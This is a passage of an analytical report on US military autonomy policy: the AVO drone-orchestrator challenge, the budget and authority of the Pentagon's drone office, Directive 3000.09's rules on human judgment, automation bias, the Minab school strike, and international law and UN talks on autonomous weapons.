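The industry day, in Reston, Virginia, is already full, and each company may send only two people, according to the event's registration page, DRPM-UxS's *Project Agincourt* (2026). The page does not mention AVO, but the event would still be a natural occasion for officials to discuss the programme, since many of the companies that make drones or control software will presumably attend. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced an AVO result, winner or contract between 19 November and early December.

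#### What needs Congress

Existing law lets the president establish combatant commands, so Vincent's claim that a new one requires authorization by law is probably too strong. But Congress controls most of what would make this command unusual. Only Congress can give it a separate budget or new legal powers to buy equipment, and the Senate has to confirm a four-star commander.

The annual defence authorization act is the obvious bill to use, since the Senate committee has already included a command in its version. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in September that Congress had not yet passed the act for 2027.

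West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could presumably give the command much of the control over drone programmes that DRPM-UxS has now, but he cannot delegate powers he does not hold.

AVO can go ahead before any of this happens, because DRPM-UxS can already direct the services to buy software and give those purchases priority. The missing legislation would not be a good reason for AVO to have no contract by the middle of 2027.

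### The budget

A lack of money would be a better one. The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for DAWG depended almost entirely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority.

| DAWG funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027, regular budget | $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027, through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
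| House committee's bill for 2027 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | An additional $3 billion |

By September, reconciliation looked increasingly likely to fail, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). Lt. Gen. Steven Marks, DAWG's director, said he did not know whether he would get the full amount and that his greatest concern was getting nothing. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and will take control in January, so DAWG now looks very unlikely to get the $53.6 billion.

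The House figure, from the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, matches the regular request of $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an "additional" $3 billion, presumably on top of that request. The Senate total would then be $4 billion, about 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget but only 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

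The senators moved this money into the regular budget because they think progress on drones depends on steady annual increases. They wrote in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve that progress. Their argument is especially strong for an orchestrator, because an army can buy drones once and store them, but somebody has to update the software whenever a new drone arrives or an enemy finds a new way to jam the old ones.

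The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its bills for the year on 16 November, more than six weeks into the 2027 budget year. Neither defence bill appears to have become law by early December. Congress usually covers such gaps with temporary bills that hold spending near the previous year's level. That would give DAWG roughly $225.9 million a year.

There appears to be no public total for autonomy software. Inside Government Contracts put the Pentagon's entire request for drones and counter-drone systems at about $74 billion, including hardware. Marks said that all of DAWG's systems are classified. As a rough guide to scale, the AVO Challenge offers up to $100 million in prizes, or 44% of DAWG's 2026 budget, although DIU and the Navy also run the contest and may be paying for part of it.

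### Should one office have this much power?

The argument for a single authority starts with the failures of the divided system. Defense One wrote that Replicator suffered from having no permanent home or consistent funding. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* compares the proposed command to Space Command and Cyber Command, and argues that Congress has authorized such commands when the services' separate efforts led to duplication or dangerous gaps.

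The case for a single owner is even stronger for an orchestrator of mixed fleets than for a drone, because the orchestrator does not belong to any one military service. DRPM-UxS can now pay for such a program, set its standards and arrange its maintenance.

Marks visited a Special Forces group in Alabama that was using six to eight unmanned systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills. He wants to pick one or two and standardize them across the force. With AVO, soldiers could instead keep all of them and learn a single set of controls. That could make Marks's cuts less urgent, but somebody would have to keep the software working with up to eight systems instead of one or two.

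Centralization may also be less complete than the June memo suggests. Two days after Hegseth proposed his command, the Army set up its own autonomy command, according to Demarest's *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026). West and Strasiser want to move buying decisions and money to front-line units, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If a hundred units each choose their own drones, the Pentagon will end up with a very mixed fleet. Such a fleet can meet common standards only if the office enforces them strictly, even when a unit urgently wants a drone that does not comply.

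#### Buying and judging readiness

The same office will buy drones and autonomy software, oversee their tests and decide when they are ready. West and Strasiser also want to measure success by how quickly a problem at the front gets a working solution, which gives the office a reason to approve software early.

Strasiser promoted AVO in November, and he helps run the office that can declare it ready. He may judge it fairly, but an outsider would trust a favourable verdict more from someone who had not already praised the software.

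The best reply is that separate buyers and testers can argue for months while soldiers go without equipment. DRPM-UxS can stop a system as well as approve one, and West and Strasiser wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". The June memo provides for a board, chaired by the deputy secretary and including the service secretaries, to give the office direction and recommendations. But all the board's members work for the Pentagon, and West now answers directly to Hegseth, who has pushed hardest for speed.

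In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense said the command's purpose was to cut out oversight by sending untested autonomous weapons into combat. Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on the battlefield when feasible. He would not call this avoiding oversight, and he could reasonably defend it by pointing to Ukraine, because no test range can reproduce an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks.

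That defence works better for drones than for an orchestrator. If a new model of drone fails in combat, the unit loses some cheap drones and can use another model. A fault in the orchestrator could disable or misdirect every vehicle it commands at once. AVO therefore needs more testing before combat than the drones it controls.

#### Secrecy and outside interests

Turse also quotes an anonymous former Pentagon official who expects "a fiasco financially" but, in Turse's account, offered no estimate of the waste. The June memo gives a more specific reason for concern, because it makes DRPM-UxS responsible for deciding what information about its own programmes is secret, subject to a formal delegation for top-secret material. It also puts the office in charge of discussing those programmes with Congress, and other parts of the Pentagon must coordinate with it before they do so.

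Offices that run military programmes often have a say in what to classify. If the software failed half its missions, the people with the most to lose from publishing that result could therefore have a large say in whether outsiders saw it. An enemy could use detailed results to find weaknesses, which is a reason to classify them, but Congress can demand information as a condition of funding. The Pentagon has not said how detailed the published AVO results will be.

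Turse's criticism about conflicts of interest mainly concerns Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare that Hegseth announced on the same day as the command. The study's leaders include Elon Musk, whose companies SpaceX and xAI were reportedly selected for the AVO Challenge, and Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which won one of the 2024 contracts for similar software. Neither man has a reported role in judging AVO, so the conflict is indirect, but both men's companies could profit if the study recommends large groups of autonomous vehicles. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by publishing the study's recommendations and keeping its leaders out of related purchases.

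The Pentagon's policy chief, not DRPM-UxS, remains in charge of the rules on autonomous weapons, although the June memo requires him to coordinate any policy on unmanned systems with DRPM-UxS.

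## Rules on human control of armed drones, 2012 to 2026

Most of the rules that the policy chief oversees are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. It sets a standard of human judgment for weapons that can find or attack targets by themselves, and it requires senior officials to review some of those weapons. It does not ban any of them or require a person to approve each strike.

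Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said it keeps a human "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The text contains no such requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the directive in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

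### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once somebody switches it on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it can still find possible targets, time the shot and home in on the target by itself.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore carry out an order to attack "the four tanks at the crossroads", but an order to attack "any tank north of the river" requires an autonomous one.

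The directive still classes a weapon as autonomous if the software selects the targets and a supervisor can only step in to stop it. It calls such a weapon "operator-supervised", which is roughly what others call having a human on the loop.

The definitions concern only the choice of targets, so most of an orchestrator's work, such as dividing up a search, planning routes and replacing a broken drone, does not affect whether a fleet counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

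### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same phrase appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Paul Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 version. In an annotated copy of the new version for CNAS (2023), he wrote that changing the phrase would have been very significant, since American diplomats rely on it at the United Nations.

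Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up such ambiguities. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. This reasoning is fair, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, whereas an attack on a parked truck can usually wait until somebody has checked the target. But a standard this flexible is hard to enforce, because a commander can defend almost any level of judgment as appropriate to the situation.

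Some other requirements are more specific. A weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area the operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask for new input. The display has to show which actions the operator must perform, which actions the system will perform, and the system's current status. DIU's warning to the AVO companies about "false assumptions of control" fits the display requirement.

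The services must also certify that operators are trained to use the weapon with appropriate judgment. This requirement conflicts with the idea of AVO as software for untrained users. Such users may be able to manage a coast search with unarmed drones, but the directive would not allow them to control armed ones.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the research chief for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The research chief, Emil Michael, would be reviewing a programme he helped to launch.

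The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

The last three exemptions cover only weapons aimed at objects, not people. Suppose an orchestrator directs ten armed boats around a crewed ship. The boats could shoot down incoming drones under supervision without senior approval, but letting them search for and sink enemy vessels would require it.

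The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon that also has an autonomous mode, which needs approval even if its operators nearly always choose the targets. An ordinary weapon also needs approval if someone modifies it to become autonomous. A software update could therefore turn thousands of drones that never needed a review into a weapon that does, without any change to the drones themselves.

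The AVO Challenge probably did not need this approval. An official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 said the directive did not cover laboratory work or field experiments. The directive's text does apply to testing in general, but its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Pentagon would need approval before it gave units an orchestrator that could choose targets.

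#### Is an orchestrator a weapon?

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It defines an operator as a person, so if orchestrator software chose a drone's target, no operator selected it, and the drone and the software together form an autonomous weapon. A software company would therefore seem to have a weak case for arguing that its orchestrator is a planning tool and that each drone is semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives.

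CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should state this outright. Its proposed definition would cover any software that can select and engage targets, whether it runs on a drone or directs drones from elsewhere. This would prevent a company from avoiding the review by moving the decision to another computer. CSIS would also include any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that could include a program that only sorts photographs for analysts, and three senior officials cannot review every such program.

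### Has the Pentagon changed or waived the rules?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He did not specify new wording. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

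The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the standard of human judgment and the law of war still apply. There is no public record of a waiver in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that nobody granted one. The Pentagon discloses little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has passed a section on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

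A Senate committee wants to write the review into law. Its draft for 2027 would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The senators still support autonomous weapons and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check the weapons, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

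### Three ways to give the order

Suppose one operator commands 12 armed drones, and the enemy has missile launchers near a port. The directive does not specify what she must know before an attack. The last column of the table lists what she would need to know to exercise real judgment and follow the law of war.

| What the operator does | Category | Senior approval | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
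| Picks each target | Semi-autonomous | No, if the system has no autonomous mode | What the target is, who is near it, and what could change before impact |
| Approves a plan that lists several targets | Semi-autonomous, if the drones can attack only those targets | No, on the same condition | The same for every target, and what each drone will do if its target has moved |
| Sets an area and a target type | Autonomous | Yes, twice | What else is in the area, how often the software makes mistakes there, and when the order expires |

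#### The operator picks each target

A scout drone sends pictures of six vehicles, and the operator identifies two of them as launchers and marks them for attack. The attack drones then fly there by themselves. If the enemy jams their radio link on the way, the drones can continue, and they still count as semi-autonomous weapons because the operator chose the targets.

The drone also has to hit the vehicle the operator chose. The directive allows homing weapons that find the target after launch, but operators have to follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the weapon will detect only the chosen target. If a bus parks beside a targeted launcher during the flight, the attack may no longer be sound, even though the operator's choice was.

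#### The operator approves a plan

The software proposes a list of 12 launchers and assigns a drone to each. The operator's approval of the list counts as selecting the targets if the list identifies particular launchers. How well she can judge the targets depends on how much time she has. If she has six minutes to approve the list, she has an average of 30 seconds per target, and some of the pictures she sees may be older than others.

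The category may no longer apply if the targets move. Just Security describes drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The formation was a specific target group, but it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. At 30 km/h, a tank can drive 10 km in 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres, and any tank they found could have come from somewhere else. The safest rule is for the drones to send new pictures to the operator, or to return if they cannot reach the operator.

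A plan can also describe an action without naming a target. In Scout AI's Fury demonstration, the operator approved the plan before any drone had found the vehicle that was attacked. If nobody had identified that vehicle beforehand and nobody approved the attack after a drone found it, the software selected the target, and approving the plan did not make the weapon semi-autonomous.

#### The software chooses

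If an operator orders drones to destroy any missile launcher within 5 km of a port during the next hour, the drones are autonomous weapons, even if she watches each one and can call it back.

She needs to know a lot about the area, but not each target in advance. Suppose the software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for launchers. If there are 10 launchers and 200 lorries near the port, it will mark on average 9.5 launchers and 4 lorries, so about 30% of its targets will be civilian. In a desert with 10 launchers and only 10 lorries, the same software will mark on average 0.2 lorries, or about 2% of its targets.

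An accuracy figure from a test range is therefore of little use to her unless she knows what was on the range. The directive partly accounts for this by requiring a new review if a unit wants to use a weapon in an environment substantially different from the one the Pentagon approved it for.

### Can one person judge so many attacks?

Critics doubt that one person supervising many drones can make a real decision about each attack. Workload findings from OFFSET support this doubt, because commanders struggled most when several things went wrong at once, which is also when a mistaken attack is most likely.

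In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. He authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

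The story is an odd one to support Ramos's argument, since a human made the mistake despite having good information and trained observers. Ramos admits that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions. But he argues that a street in wartime requires judgment about people's intentions, which software cannot supply. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air, where fewer things could be mistaken for a target.

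The lorry calculation supports that distinction, and it complicates the design of software that commands a mixed fleet, because an order that is reasonable for boats on the open sea may be reckless for ground robots in a town. The orchestrator should therefore have separate limits for each combination of place and vehicle type, and it should reject any attempt to apply an order meant for one combination to another.

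Defenders reply that nobody has to judge each shot if the commander has judged the limits properly. This argument is persuasive for a short attack on an isolated military site, but an attack on a busy port would require the commander to predict which civilians will arrive during the next hour, which no display can show.

### Do people simply agree with the machine?

Requiring a person to approve every target helps only if that person sometimes refuses. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

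Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, people who used it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for people without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, people followed it about 65% of the time, although they had reliable instruments that contradicted it.

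If operators of armed drones behaved the same way, they would reject only about a third of the software's wrong targets. They could do much better, since the volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life depended on their answers. They could also do worse, because the volunteers did not have to decide under fire.

Training helps, but a small amount may not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the study is only indirect evidence about soldiers, but it suggests that a short course on AVO could lead operators to trust the software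 too much.

One remedy is to have the operator say what she thinks a vehicle is before she sees the software's answer. The software would raise an alarm if it disagreed. This would take time, so it would limit the number of drones she could command. Another remedy is to insert known false targets during exercises and count how many she approves. The Pentagon could then measure human judgment instead of relying on the word "appropriate".

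### The strike on a school in Minab

An American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Turse writes that Tomahawk missiles levelled the building.

AI's role in it is much less clear. Newsweek reported that the military's Maven system, which Palantir built, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

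Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said a human makes the final decision. That may be true, but a person can make the final decision and still approve a target from an old picture.

A strike like this would probably not have needed the directive's senior review, even if AI suggested the target. Tomahawks normally fly to targets that people have chosen, so they are not autonomous weapons. The case is poor evidence about drones that choose their own targets. If the press reports are right, it is better evidence of a danger Horowitz described to ChinaTalk in March, when he said he thought generals who trust their dashboards too much were a larger risk than killer drones.

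A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people were working at once, so each target may have received much more than 86 seconds of attention. But an orchestrator would make the later steps of an attack faster, putting more pressure on the people who check the targets. Showing the age of every picture next to the approval button would be a simple precaution, but it would not help if, as the reports suggest, people ignored warnings they already had.

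### Fluent answers to misread orders

A language model can misread an order and then describe its mistake in clear English. With armed drones, a small misreading can change the legal category of the weapon. Suppose an operator sees two launchers on her screen and says, "Take out the launchers by the pier," meaning those two. The model could instead write a task to attack any launcher near the pier, which would leave the choice of targets to the software.

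If the software then reads back "Attacking launchers by the pier", she will hear nothing wrong, because the sentence fits both meanings. A map with two marked vehicles would look very different from one with a shaded search area, so the operator should approve the map rather than the sentence.

Ordinary code can provide a second safeguard. The form the model fills in could require an identification number for each target, and drones without approval for autonomous attacks could reject any order that lacks one. The model then could not widen the order by accident, although it could still enter the wrong number.

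### Limits, logs and jamming

Defenders of this kind of software compare it with how soldiers fight now, which is often worse than critics assume. CSIS describes three to six people working on a single small-drone attack in Ukraine. They are tired, watch poor video, and may keep few records. Software can enforce a boundary every time and record who approved which target, when, and from which picture.

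Records are most useful after an attack. An investigator could use them to establish whether the operator approved the wrong target or the software changed the target after approval, and the Pentagon could then correct any fault in every copy of the software. Records help only if someone outside the programme can read them. The case for better displays is weaker because there is little public evidence of how well operators judge real targets with them.

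The strongest practical argument for autonomy is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. If a person had to control the weapon at every moment, most drones would be useless in much of Ukraine. CSIS adds that the United States cannot wait while Russia learns from its V2U attack drone. However, CSIS is inconsistent about the V2U, describing it as fully autonomous but also writing that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy".

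Jamming does not by itself justify letting software choose targets. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the targets on Russian airfields, and the drones could continue after losing the signal, according to Just Security. This required autonomous flight and accurate aim, but parked aircraft are easier to hit because they stay in place. Against launchers that move every ten minutes, a drone that may attack only what the operator saw will often return without attacking or be wasted.

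The military has to decide how much that loss matters. Losing a few $5,000 drones is much less serious than hitting a bus, so the case for waiting is strong. It is weaker if the launcher is about to fire at a crowded base.

Trump's June memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either with a drone that is out of contact. The Senate committee's draft would require a way to return to manual control, which is also impossible without contact. A time limit built into the drone would at least keep it from following an old order indefinitely.

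### Humanitarian law

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever the weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

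These duties fall on people, but they do not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who lets software choose the targets has to make the assessment in advance, for the whole area and period. An order that would be lawful if it lasted 20 minutes may be unlawful if it lasts four hours, because the road past the port may be empty at 6 a.m. and have children walking along it to school at 8 a.m.

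Responsibility is harder to assign than the duty itself. If the drones in Just Security's example hit the wrong tanks after the formation scattered, the situation would have changed since the commander approved the attack. Lawyers still disagree about whether and how the commander would be responsible. A programmer in another country is even less likely to be put on trial. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by naming, before each mission, the officer responsible for any target the software selects.

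Allies also use different standards. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The terms are similar enough for joint exercises, but in combat an American operator commanding British drones through an orchestrator would need to know whose rules govern when the drones may attack.

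### The UN talks

In 2013, governments agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a formal group, which was still discussing a draft text in 2025. The UN set a goal of reaching a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

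The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that more countries and organisations now want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. At the talks in September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people or behave unpredictably, and to limit the others by type of target, area and duration.

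Under the Red Cross's proposal, the operator could still pick each launcher or approve a list of them. She might also be able to set an area and a target type, if the area were small, the order lasted only a short time and the targets were purely military. She could not tell the drones to attack any soldier they found. The directive does not ban this, although such a weapon would need the senior review.

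The treaty's members were due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November 2026. The outcome is unclear. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol, which would bind only the states that accept it. Its limits would apply to AVO only if the United States accepted it or the Pentagon adopted similar limits in its own directive.
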